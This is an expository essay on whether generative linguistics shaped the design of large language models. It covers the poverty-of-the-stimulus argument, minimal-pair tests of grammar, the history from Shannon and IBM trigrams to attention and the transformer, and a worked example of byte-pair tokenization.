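# Linguistic Theory and the Design of Large Language Models: Innate Structure versus Scale

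## What generative linguistics claims, and how a language model works

Generative linguistics, a tradition begun by Noam Chomsky in the 1950s, describes a speaker's grammatical knowledge as an explicit system that generates sentence structures. Most linguists in this tradition also hold that part of this system is innate. A large language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. It learns to predict text from an enormous number of examples. Although nobody writes a grammar into them, today's models produce fluent, grammatical sentences. Linguists, cognitive scientists and engineers disagree about what this implies for theories of how people learn language.

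Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, trace the generative school to an argument against the idea that people could learn the structure of a language from its statistics. In 1957 Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless." Neither string makes sense, and Chomsky assumed that neither had ever occurred in English conversation, so a statistical model would have to reject both on the same grounds. Yet English speakers hear at once that the first is a sentence and the second is not. Since they can't be relying on familiar word sequences, the generative account holds that they recognize a pattern of categories (adjective, adjective, noun, verb, adverb) that English grammar allows, whatever words fill it.

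### Phrases and the rules that use them

Words also group into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases. This grouping is hierarchical structure, and linguists usually draw it as a tree. For "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" a simplified tree looks like this:

```
Sentence
├── Noun phrase: the keys to the cabinet
│   ├── the keys
│   └── Prepositional phrase: to the cabinet
│       ├── to
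│       └── Noun phrase: the cabinet
└── Verb phrase: are on the table
    ├── are
    └── Prepositional phrase: on the table
        ├── on
        └── Noun phrase: the table
```

Substitution gives evidence for these groups: "they" can replace "the keys to the cabinet," but no English word can replace "cabinet are." Lasnik and Lidz (2016), in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, list three roles of phrases: they carry the units of meaning, they let one type of phrase recur within a sentence, and they are what grammatical rules move or delete. The tree also shows a noun phrase inside another noun phrase. This is recursion, and it has no grammatical stopping point ("the keys to the cabinet in the office of the dentist"), so a finite grammar can cover an unlimited number of sentences. The tree also explains why the verb is "are": the subject phrase centers on "keys," even though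 the singular "cabinet" is right next to the verb.

Generative linguists generalize from such cases to the principle of structure dependence, that grammatical rules refer to phrases and not to word positions counted from the left. The standard example is the English yes/no question. "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?", and two different rules would produce that result. One moves the leftmost "is" to the front, and the other moves the "is" that follows the whole subject phrase. The rules give different results only when the subject contains its own "is", as in "The man who is tall is happy." The first rule then gives "Is the man who tall is happy?", which no English speaker says, while the second gives the grammatical question "Is the man who is tall happy?"

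Counting from the left looks like the easier rule, and Chomsky thought it significant that languages avoid it. In passages that Lasnik and Lidz reprint, he lists other operations that would be simple to state: reversing the sentence, swapping its odd and even words, and inserting a marker at its midpoint. He says that no human language forms questions in any of these ways.

### The poverty of the stimulus

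The argument from the poverty of the stimulus starts from the question of how a child comes to choose the phrase-based rule. The full argument is as follows.

1. A child has to arrive at one grammar out of many conceivable ones.
2. The sentences the child hears fit several of those grammars equally well.
3. Some sentences would decide the matter, but children hear them too rarely, or never.
4. Children arrive at the adult grammar anyway.
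5. So something in the child, over and above the data, favors that grammar.
6. General-purpose learning could not supply that preference, so it must be specific to language.

Not everyone who endorses the argument takes it to its final step. *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears* (Pearl, 2021) concludes only that children have prior knowledge or abilities of some sort, which is step 5. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) describes the nativist version, which concludes with step 6.

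Critics have also challenged step 3. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, examined four well-known cases and judged that none held up. For questions like "Is the man who is tall happy?", they estimated that at least 1 percent of the questions in a typical body of text were relevant, enough for a child to hear about 7,500 before the age of three. Lasnik and Lidz object that these figures came from newspapers. Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang found the relevant sentences in less than 0.07 percent of utterances in speech to children. Lasnik and Lidz also argue that such questions would not be enough, however often children heard them. Hearing "Is the man who is tall happy?" refutes the leftmost-"is" rule but does not rule out other wrong rules. A rule that moved the last "is" in the sentence would produce the same question but fail on "The man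 is happy that she is here."

Much therefore depends on what counts as evidence. Researchers sort it along two dimensions, shown here for the question rule.

| | Positive evidence: what speakers do say | Negative evidence: what speakers do not say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Direct:** about the construction itself | The child hears "Is the man who is tall happy?" | An adult tells the child that "Is the man who tall is happy?" is wrong |
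| **Indirect:** relevant only by inference | The child hears "I like the man who is tall" and infers that "the man who is tall" is a unit | The child notices that a form never turns up, or that an adult has rephrased it |

Direct negative evidence is scarce because parents seldom correct grammar outright, and children seem to ignore the corrections they do get. Adults sometimes correct more subtly, by rephrasing what the child said. In one of Pearl's examples, a child says "I saw this penguin did what" and the adult answers "Right, you saw what this penguin did." The child benefits only if they realize that the adult's version replaces their own.

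A learner can also get evidence from the sentences it never hears. Suppose grammar A allows *a* sentences, and grammar B allows all of those plus *b* more. If speakers are equally likely to say any sentence their grammar allows, a sentence that both grammars allow has probability 1/*a* under A and 1/(*a* + *b*) under B. When B allows twice as many sentences as A, each such sentence doubles the odds of A over B, and ten of them multiply the odds by 1,024, even though B allows all ten. Lasnik and Lidz accept this arithmetic but point out that a learner can only compare grammars it can formulate, so a child who reasons this way about phrases must already be able to represent phrases.

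### Three claims about bias

People often conflate the claims in steps 5 and 6. Learners need some bias as a matter of logic. Futrell and Mahowald illustrate this with dots that lie along a straight line. Endlessly many wavy lines also pass through those dots, so whatever makes people draw the straight one cannot come from the dots. Machine-learning researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another that fits the same data. Linguists accept that learners need such a bias whether they defend or reject an inborn grammar. The bias behind a particular choice need not be inborn, since a four-year-old may approach complicated questions with habits formed on simple ones. Pearl observes that the earlier learning needed a bias as well. The explanation must therefore eventually include something that children have and kittens lack.

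A further claim is that the bias is specific to language. Universal grammar here means a proposed set of inborn, language-specific constraints on which grammars a human can acquire. Some writers use the term for anything innate that helps with language, and hardly anyone denies that universal grammar exists in that loose sense. The rival view is that learners rely on innate biases that serve thinking in general, such as a preference for simple hypotheses or a tendency to group things into parts and subparts. Pearl notes that the burden of proof is uneven, because defenders of the language-specific view need just one piece of inborn knowledge that serves language alone, while their opponents have to show that general abilities suffice in every case.

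The strongest claim is that the bias consists of hard limits, so that human learners cannot entertain some grammars at all. Lasnik and Lidz write that some hypotheses "simply will not enter into" children's calculations. This claim is attractive partly because the same restriction would explain both how children learn from thin data and why the world's languages resemble one another. A child with a soft bias could formulate the leftmost-"is" rule, and would adopt it given enough evidence, but starts out leaning toward the phrase-based one. Whether a bias is hard is a separate question from whether it is specific to language. A limit on memory would be hard without being specific to grammar, and an inborn leaning toward phrase-based rules could be specific to language and still give way to evidence.

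Usage-based linguists hold that grammar emerges without an inborn grammar, through general learning from the language people hear and use. This learning includes remembering stretches of speech, tracking which words occur together and working out what a speaker means. On this view, a child treats "the man who is tall" as a unit because it refers to one person and because such strings recur as a block in many sentences. Lasnik and Lidz agree that word statistics provide evidence of phrases, since words inside a phrase occur together more reliably than words on either side of a boundary. But they deny that this evidence is enough, because a child who has found the phrases still has to know that rules move only phrases.

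### From a string of words to a prediction

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is the unit of text a model reads and predicts, often a piece of a word. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), uses the opening "So long and thanks for" as an example. A transformer, the neural network design behind current models, processes this text in the following stages.

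The software first cuts the text into tokens, and here each word can count as one. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and supplies information about the token's position. Before training, the numbers in the embeddings are random, so nothing in the list for "thanks" marks it as a noun.

The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information to each position's list from the positions before it. The network uses the lists to compute how much weight the position of "for" should give to "thanks," "long" and the rest, and blends in their contents in those proportions. Another part of the layer transforms each list separately, and the next layer repeats the process on the result. After the last layer, the list at "for" reflects the whole opening, not just that word.

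From this last list the network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These four add up to one, but a real model also assigns a little probability to every other token. To generate text, the software draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the end and runs the network again. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77.

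Training uses existing text, so the next word is always known. If it was "all," the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave that word, which is −log₂ 0.44, or about 1.2 bits. A probability of 0.01 would have meant an error of 6.6 bits. An algorithm then works out whether raising or lowering each of the model's weights, the adjustable numbers in the network, would have reduced the error, and shifts each weight slightly in that direction. The weights include the embeddings. Pretraining repeats this process over a vast body of text; chat assistants then get extra training on instructions and suitable responses. The pretraining procedure is defined without reference to nouns, subjects or phrases. If a trained model handles "the keys to the cabinet" as a unit, it does so because that reduced the error during training.

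Researchers summarize how badly a model predicts a text with a number called perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(average error per token, in bits)

For "all" followed by "the," the errors are 1.18 and 0.38 bits, the average is 0.78, and the perplexity is about 1.7. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 1.7 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and blind guessing over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 50,000. But perplexity also depends on much besides grammar. Jurafsky and Martin point out that predicting the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2" takes arithmetic, and that naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* takes knowledge of books. A model can lower its perplexity by learning either, without getting better at grammar.

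### Why researchers test grammar with minimal pairs

The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. It is not a reliable measure of grammaticality, because it also depends on how common the words are, how long the sentence is, and how plausible it is. Futrell and Mahowald give an example from GPT-2, a small model by present standards. It assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common.

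Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, put this into a formula. They treat a string *s* as the result of a message *m* and a variable *g*, which records whether the speaker worded the message grammatically:

P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) · P(*g* | *m*) · P(*m*), summed over all *m* and *g*

A grammatical sentence can therefore have a low probability because its message is unlikely. GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge," since people rarely write about several moons. Suppose two strings express the same message, but one is correct and the other contains a single error. If errors have a small probability ε, spread over K possible kinds, the correct string has a probability of roughly P(*m*)(1 − ε), and the faulty one roughly P(*m*)(1 − ε)ε/K. Dividing the first by the second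 cancels P(*m*) and leaves K/ε, which depends only on the error.

For that reason, researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to the two sentences of a minimal pair, which are nearly identical except that one is grammatical and the other is not. After "The keys to the cabinet," the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is." The words before the verb are the same in both sentences, so their plausibility doesn't affect the comparison. A program that only counted sequences of up to four words would fail, because a four-word sequence ending in the verb doesn't include "keys." Testing all four combinations of "key" or "keys" with "is" or "are" also removes any advantage "is" might have from being the more common word.

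Some linguists think the method is too generous to models. People can judge a sentence without a partner to compare it with, and Evelina Leivada and colleagues have argued that, if probability reflected grammar, some cutoff should separate good sentences from bad. Hu and colleagues reply that no such cutoff should be expected, even from a model with excellent grammar, because a sentence's probability depends far more on its message than on whether it contains a grammatical error. They also advise against asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical, since a model whose training text lacked the word "grammatical" could have the same command of sentence structure and still be unable to answer. A more serious worry is that a badly chosen pair lets a model succeed on shallow cues. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that programs that only count short word sequences do fairly well on parts of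 one widely used collection of pairs, so a good score is weak evidence of grammatical knowledge until the researcher has excluded such shortcuts.

In *Large language models are not about natural language*, nativists such as Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) argue that human language rests on a mental system that builds hierarchical structures recursively and grows with minimal outside input. They conclude that models that need vast amounts of text are useless to linguistics. Advocates of scale hold that a general-purpose network, given enough text and computing power, acquires grammar as a by-product of prediction and needs no built-in linguistic knowledge.

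## Where the parts of a language model came from

Linguistic theory could have influenced the design of language models, or the finished models could resemble what linguists describe. Neither implies the other. For example, engineers who knew no linguistics could still build a network that learns to use noun phrases. Influence can be checked against the historical record, which is fairly good for the main design choices: training by prediction, neural networks that process sequences, attention, the transformer, and scale.

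### Prediction, and Chomsky's objection to it

The prediction objective comes from information theory. In 1948 Claude Shannon, who was working on telecommunication, proposed measuring the information in a message by its probability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) traces the first statistical work on language processing to Shannon's experiments, published in 1951, in predicting the next letter of an English text from the letters before it. A program can make such predictions by counting how often each letter or word follows each short sequence. Such programs are called n-gram models, where n is the length of the sequences they count.

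Chomsky used "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to attack these models. In the passage Futrell and Mahowald quote, he assumed that no part of the sentence or its reversal had ever occurred in English, and concluded that the two strings were "equally 'remote'" from English. Whether this follows depends on how a model handles word sequences that are absent from its data, and the models of 1957 did very little with them.

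He also doubted that a mechanical procedure could extract a grammar from a body of text. The structuralists, whose school generative linguistics displaced in America, had hoped for such a "discovery procedure." Portelance and Jasbi (2025), in *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics*, recall that Chomsky tried to devise one in 1953, but it was so complex that it attracted little interest. Since then, generative linguists have mostly compared grammars that linguists had already proposed. Portelance and Jasbi regard language models as promising discovery procedures because the models start from text and very few assumptions about its structure.

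### Grammars written by hand

If statistics could not capture grammar, people would have to write the rules by hand, and many researchers did so in the 1960s and 1970s. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU carried out English commands in a simulated world of toy blocks. LUNAR answered questions about the Apollo 11 moon rocks for NASA. Its parser, inspired by Chomsky's grammar of the time, applied rules recursively to turn each question into a deeper structural representation.

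These programs worked with limited vocabularies on narrow subjects. They were hard to extend because the rules took a great deal of labor to write and could fail on wording that the programmers had not foreseen. Ambiguity was a different problem. Portelance and Jasbi give the example "pancakes or bacon and eggs." A phrase-structure grammar provides two trees for this phrase. In one, the choice is between pancakes and a plate of bacon and eggs, and in the other, the eggs come with either pancakes or bacon. Both trees are correct for a linguist's purposes, but a program that takes breakfast orders has to pick one, and the grammar alone provides no basis for choosing.

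Some hand-written grammars did grow large. Butt (2024), in *LLMs and syntactic theory*, writes from the perspective of Lexical Functional Grammar, a generative theory that represents relations such as subject and object directly. Researchers at PARC, a laboratory in California, expanded an English grammar of this type enough to found a company, Powerset, on it. Microsoft bought Powerset in 2008 for an estimated $100 million. Butt, who worked on large grammars of this type, reports that the builders still had to weight rules and words by preference and probability.

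### Speech recognition at IBM

Prediction became a practical tool in speech recognition. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, gives a participant's history. IBM started its research group in 1972 because it worried that customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and somebody suggested that recognizing speech would use up a lot more. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, took over the group that summer. It treated recognition as the problem of recovering a message from a noisy channel:

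best guess = the word string W that maximizes P(A | W) · P(W)

Here A is the recorded sound and W is a sequence of words. P(A | W) is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and P(W) is the probability that someone would say those words at all. "Ice cream" and "I scream" sound much the same, so the choice between them depends mostly on P(W). The IBM group named the component that supplies P(W) the "language model" and also coined the term "perplexity."

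At first the group recognized only sentences from a small artificial grammar, which produced sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Around 1978 it moved on to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. It then had no grammar to supply P(W). Everyone assumed that the answer would involve English grammar. The linguist Stan Petrick had said, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar," but he never did. The group settled instead for trigrams, which estimate the probability of each word from the two words before it.

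Plenty of ordinary trigrams never turned up in the training text, and a probability of zero would have guaranteed an error whenever somebody said one. The group therefore blended three frequencies:

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ · f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ · f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ · f(w₃)

Each f is a relative frequency in the training text, and the weights λ add up to one. Suppose "thanks for lunch" never occurs, "lunch" makes up 1 percent of the words after "for" and 0.1 percent of all words, and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The probability of "lunch" is then 0 + 0.003 + 0.0001, or 0.0031.

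If no two neighboring words of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" have ever occurred together in either order, the first two terms of this formula are always zero, and only the frequencies of the single words are left. Their product is the same in any order, so the model gives the sentence and its reversal exactly the same probability, as Chomsky inferred. Blending solves the problem of zeros but doesn't answer his argument. To do that, a model has to recognize an unseen pair of words as an instance of a familiar kind.

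Linguists know Jelinek mainly for his quip that the recognizer improved every time a linguist left, but he was friendlier to linguistics than the quip suggests. As a student he sat in on Chomsky's lectures and wanted to switch to linguistics, but his adviser objected. He then chose a job at Cornell because the linguist Charles Hockett proposed that they work together, but by the time he arrived, Hockett preferred to compose operas. At IBM his group remained convinced that grammar would beat trigrams, and was disappointed when adding the parts of speech of the preceding words did not help.

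### Networks that read sequences

The recurrent neural network has the clearest link to linguistics. Jeffrey Elman, who had a doctorate in the subject, published an influential early version in 1990. Futrell and Mahowald describe his aim as finding linguistic structure in time, a problem he took from linguistics and the psychology of language. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and uses each word to update a list of numbers called its hidden state. After "The keys to the cabinet," the state can still contain information about the plural "keys," which a trigram model can no longer use. Elman built no grammar into the network, and nothing in its design corresponds to a phrase or a part of speech.

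Neural networks also changed how language models represent individual words. In work published in 2000 and expanded in 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to predict words, and it learned an embedding for each word in the process. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings, which fits Zellig Harris's structuralist idea that the contexts a word appears in reveal its meaning.

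This is what the trigram model lacked. When a network has seen "big dogs sleep soundly" and many sentences like it, and has learned similar embeddings for "big" and "green" and for "soundly" and "furiously," the evidence carries over to "green ideas sleep furiously." It doesn't carry over to the reversal, because few sentences put words of those kinds in that order. So Chomsky's step from "never occurred" to "equally remote" fails for models of this type. His observation about speakers survives, since the network succeeds by learning something that does the work of grammatical categories. (The original pair is useless as a test by now. As Portelance and Jasbi joke, anyone who has taken a linguistics course has very likely seen both strings, and the same must go for any model trained on the internet.)

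### Attention and the transformer

Attention comes from machine translation. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced it in 2014 to learn alignment and translation at the same time. Aligning two sentences means working out which words in one correspond to which words in the other, a task that can be described without mentioning phrases. Their network weighted every position in the source sentence separately for each word of the translation, so it could use a German verb at the end of a clause when the English sentence needed the verb early.

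Engineers at first added attention to recurrent networks. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and called the result the transformer. Its central formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each position, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, it multiplies that position's query by the key of each position it may draw on, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. It divides each score by √d, where d is the length of a key (64 in the original design), because very large scores would slow down learning. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to one, and the position's new list is the weighted average of the values. For example, if three positions score 16, 8 and 0, dividing by 8 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the weights are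 about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training determines how the network computes queries, keys and values, so it also determines which words draw on which. Each layer runs eight of these calculations, called heads, in parallel.

The paper gives three reasons for preferring attention: the amount of computation in each layer, how much of it can run in parallel, and how many steps a signal takes between two positions. The comparison below leaves out constant factors. The sentence has *n* tokens, each embedding has *d* numbers, and *k* is the number of neighboring tokens that a convolutional network, another rival design, combines at once.

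| Type of layer | Computation per layer | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | n² · d | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | n · d² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k · n · d² | constant | logₖ n |

For a sentence of 50 tokens and embeddings of 512 numbers, attention needs roughly 1.3 million operations per layer, while a recurrent network needs 13.1 million. This advantage disappears once the text has more tokens than the embedding has numbers. Attention can also process all the words in parallel, whereas a recurrent network has to finish one word before it starts the next. This matters as much as the number of operations, because the chips that train these models perform many calculations at once.

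Path length is the only one of the three that bears on grammar. Vaswani and colleagues want short paths because networks have trouble learning dependencies between distant words, and "keys … are" is one such dependency. But they measure distance in steps through the network and cite research on training recurrent networks as evidence of the difficulty, without appealing to syntax.

The designers did have to build in word order, because the attention formula ignores it. They added to each embedding a pattern of sine and cosine values that encodes the token's position. Generative linguists hold that grammatical rules ignore positions counted from the left, but position is the only fact about sentences built into the transformer, so it has to learn any phrase structure it uses.

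Syntax appears in the transformer paper as a test. The main experiments were on translation, where the transformer scored 28.4 for English to German on a measure of overlap with human translations, more than two points above the previous best. To see whether the design would work on other tasks, Vaswani and colleagues also trained it to parse, that is, to produce a sentence's syntactic tree. Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2014), in *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, had already treated parsing like translation and found that a general-purpose network with attention could match standard parsers after training on a small set of human-drawn trees. Similar networks without attention needed much more data.

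The transformer learned from about 40,000 newspaper sentences with hand-drawn trees and scored 91.3 out of 100. The score combines the share of the transformer's phrases that were correct with the share of the correct phrases that it found. The Berkeley Parser, a specialized program, scored 90.4 on the same data. With about 17 million more sentences, whose trees came from existing parsers, the transformer reached 92.7. A network that builds phrases as part of its design scored higher, at 93.3. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to draw trees from example trees. A language model trained on plain text has no such examples, so the experiment does not show whether it learns phrases by itself.

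The appendix to "Attention Is All You Need" has diagrams of the attention weights in the trained translation model. In one, many heads link "making" to the distant words that complete the phrase "making … more difficult." In another, two heads seem to pick out what "its" refers to. Vaswani and colleagues say that many heads behave in ways that seem related to sentence structure, and present this as a side benefit of the design. They show a few chosen examples and don't measure how common such heads are. The diagrams are early evidence of a resemblance between attention patterns and sentence structure, which the designers noticed after building the model for other reasons.

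### Scale

Researchers made models bigger partly because experiments showed that size helped and partly as a deliberate policy. Vaswani and colleagues varied the size of their network and found that its BLEU score for translation rose from 23.7 with two layers to 25.8 with six. Futrell and Mahowald consider the growth in computing power the main reason that neural networks took off in the 2010s. They recall an unpromising start, when developers were pleased with a leading recurrent model of 2011 that wrote sentences like "The wild pasteured with consistent street forests."

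The best-known statement of this policy is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a computer scientist. Sutton argues that researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge to a program one of the few ways to improve it. But computation gets exponentially cheaper, and vastly more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. General methods that can use the extra computation then overtake the programs full of human knowledge. Sutton also concludes that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, so researchers should build in only the methods for discovering such complexity. For language, this means writing a program that learns the grammar instead of building the grammar in.

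Speech recognition fits the argument well. In the 1970s a US defense agency, ARPA, funded several teams to build recognizers. By Jelinek's account the best system by a clear margin was a statistical one by two graduate students, Jim and Janet Baker, while the other teams relied on stored templates and hand-written rules. The argument is weaker outside engineering, because it is about which methods work best when computers keep getting faster. A child can't switch to a faster brain every two years, so evolution may have favored built-in knowledge that engineers can leave out.

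Millière notes that virtually all modern language models are transformers. Generative linguists don't claim that this design contains a hidden grammar. Chesi (2025) thinks the models' success counts in favor of generative linguistics, but concedes in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling* that most architectures include no relevant linguistic considerations and that attention reflects none of the structural constraints linguists have found.

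### Where linguistics did enter

Linguists contributed more to the collections of language data used in the field than to the models themselves. The newspaper trees in the parsing experiment came from a treebank, a collection of sentences whose structure people have marked by hand. Jelinek's group at IBM helped create demand for treebanks. In 1987 it commissioned one from the University of Lancaster, on the principle that quantity mattered more than quality, and native speakers without linguistic training annotated it. Jelinek also urged the US government to organize large public collections of language data, which led to the Linguistic Data Consortium. A later project, Universal Dependencies, provides hand-marked grammatical relations for many languages. Butt observes that such relations, roughly who did what to whom, are far more useful in applications than the trees of mainstream generative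 theory.

The statistical study of words builds on structuralist work on distributions, and Harris's method for finding morpheme boundaries is closely related to how current models split text into tokens. Futrell and Mahowald count this work as linguistics and complain that people forget to. They add that linguists also sometimes fail to claim Chris Manning, a pioneer of neural language processing who trained as a linguist.

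Generative research contributes most directly to testing language models. Chesi (2024), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, describes SyntaxGym, a public collection of about 4,000 test sentences in 39 sets. One set uses a restriction that linguists described in the 1970s. English allows "I know what the guy broke accidentally and the mechanic fixed skilfully," where "what" is the object of both verbs, but not "I know what the guy broke accidentally and the mechanic fixed the engine skilfully," where the second verb has its own object. An engineer would be unlikely to think of testing this. But SyntaxGym appeared in 2020, three years after the transformer, so it cannot have shaped the original design.

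Formal grammar did shape programming languages. Chomsky and the mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger classified grammars by the complexity of the languages they can generate, and computer scientists adopted their classification. Futrell and Mahowald point out that all modern programming languages rest on explicit grammars. A typical rule lets an expression consist of two smaller expressions with a plus sign between them, the same kind of recursion that puts one noun phrase inside another. The designer of a programming language can choose its grammar and rule out ambiguity, which nobody can do for English.

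### Three verdicts on the influence

Futrell and Mahowald consider it "rare in the history of science" for a theory to be as disconnected from the matching technology as generative linguistics is from language models. They attribute this to a difference in goals, since generative linguists wanted to characterize a language as an abstract system that pairs forms with meanings, while a language model is a model of the stream of speech and writing that people produce. They compare the situation with the steam engine. Newton's mechanics was correct, but it did not answer engineers' questions about engines. To answer them, Sadi Carnot had to invent a new concept in 1824, which grew into entropy, a concept physicists now regard as fundamental.

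Butt thinks that verdicts of this kind lump together theories with very different records. Minimalism, the mainstream version of generative theory, tries to reduce syntax to a single operation that joins two expressions into one. Butt says that Minimalism and its forerunners are the only generative frameworks that never had a significant presence in computing, because their proponents never made them precise enough to program. Other frameworks, such as Lexical Functional Grammar, had mathematical foundations and working software from the start. Chesi, a Minimalist, largely agrees. He recalls a 2013 meeting where leading syntacticians tried to list the field's open problems and, after 16 talks, could not state them within one consistent framework. He also blames prominent colleagues for undervaluing computational work. I think all this is consistent with the narrower claim about language models.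 Butt shows that generative grammar was used in language technology, but no part of the transformer came from Lexical Functional Grammar either.

A lack of influence doesn't make a theory false. Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, objects that Chesi treats science as a purely intellectual contest, although historians and sociologists have found that social factors strongly influence which research programs succeed. Rizzi (2025), in *On the complementarity of Generative Grammar and Large Language Models*, defends even generative grammar's lack of precision. He argues that physicists don't try to describe everything that happens in a cubic meter of space, and that linguists who tried to cover every sentence would lose sight of the principles they are looking for.

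Chesi concluded in 2025 that the models' success "strongly supports several key intuitions" of generative linguistics. He compares the untrained network to the child's inborn capacity for language and the trained network to an adult's grammar. He argues that experiments with networks have given meaningful results only when the architecture was right, and cites a 1986 network that learned English past tenses and depended on a special encoding of the sounds. This is a good argument that learners need some inductive bias, which hardly anyone disputes, but it doesn't show that the bias has to be specific to language. The transformer looks like a poor example of a language-specific bias, since its designers chose it for speed and short paths.

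Chesi cites Rizzi in support, but Rizzi is more cautious. He regards generative grammar and language models as separate enterprises with common roots in the theory of computation, and remarks that ornithologists kept studying birds after the airplane was invented. He suspects that models may handle languages no child could learn, which would be a serious difference between models and children. He wants linguists to examine the trained networks to find out what principles they use.

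Portelance and Jasbi return to Chomsky's original definition of a grammar as any device that generates all the grammatical sentences of a language and no others. A language model can be such a device. But Chomsky also required a grammar to assign each sentence its correct structure, and to explain how a child arrives at that grammar from the data the child gets. A model that writes "pancakes or bacon and eggs" has produced a correct string, but we don't yet know whether anything inside the model corresponds to the phrase's two possible trees.

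## Subword tokens compared with morphemes

Linguists divide words into morphemes, such as "new" and "-est" in "newest" or "dog" and "-s" in "dogs." Many of a language model's tokens happen to be morphemes too, although byte-pair encoding, one of the standard ways of choosing tokens, began as a method for compressing files.

*A New Algorithm for Data Compression* (Gage, 1994) described byte pair encoding for programmers who were short of disk space. The algorithm finds the most frequent pair of neighboring bytes in a file, replaces every occurrence with a single byte that the file doesn't use, and repeats the process. ABABCABCD becomes XXCXCD when X stands for AB, and then XYYD when Y stands for XC. Gage thought the algorithm's main advantage was its small, fast decompression routine.

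*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) adapted the method to words. Translation networks at the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words, while the German half of the paper's training text contained 1.75 million different words. A network with a fixed list of words can't process or produce a word outside the list, but it can spell out any word if the list also contains pieces of words.

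### Byte-pair encoding on four words

The procedure starts with every word split into characters. It counts each pair of neighbors inside words, weighting each word by its frequency, and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. Then it counts again, and it stops after a number of merges that the engineer has chosen. The sample code that Sennrich and colleagues published uses a corpus with "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. (Their version also marks the ends of words, which adds a few merges that I leave out here.)

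At the start, the pairs "e" followed by "s" and "s" followed by "t" each occur nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest." When pairs tie, the code selects the one it found first.

| Merge | New symbol | Count | low | lower | newest | widest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | es | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w es t | w i d es t |
| 2 | est | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
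| 3 | lo | 7 | lo w | lo w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| 4 | low | 7 | low | low e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| 5 | ne | 6 | low | low e r | ne w est | w i d est |
| 6 | new | 6 | low | low e r | new est | w i d est |
| 7 | newest | 6 | low | low e r | newest | w i d est |

After the sixth merge, "newest" is split into "new" and "est", as a linguist would split it, but the seventh merge joins them into a single token. Five more merges would turn "widest" and "lower" into single tokens as well.

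Whether the merges produce morphemes also depends on the word counts. At the start, the pair "w" and "e" occurs eight times, twice in "lower" and six times in "newest," and it spans a morpheme boundary each time. The pair "e" and "s" occurs nine times, so it is merged first. If "widest" had occurred once instead of three times, "es" would have occurred only seven times, and the first merge would have produced "we."

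To split a new word, the software applies the same merges in the same order. It splits "lowest," which the corpus doesn't contain, into "low" and "est." It also splits "slowest" into "s," "low" and "est," although "slow" is unrelated in meaning to "low."

### Compounds, names and cognates

The reasons for splitting words were partly linguistic. Sennrich and colleagues observe that a good translator can often translate an unfamiliar word from its parts. Among 100 rare German words, they found 56 compounds, 21 names, 6 loanwords that share an origin with the English word, and 5 words with a transparent prefix or suffix. Each type needs a different kind of piece. A compound such as "Sonnensystem" (solar system) divides into words, a name may need copying or respelling letter by letter, and a loanword such as "Klaustrophobie" differs from "claustrophobia" in regular ways that a network can learn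 from short strings.

"Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units" compared byte-pair encoding with Morfessor, a program that discovers morpheme-like units statistically. Morfessor left 544,000 different units in the German text, and 237 words of a test text remained unknown. Byte-pair encoding was chosen because it needed only 63,000 units and left no words unknown. It made the text 12 percent longer, whereas splitting the text into single characters would have made it five and a half times as long.

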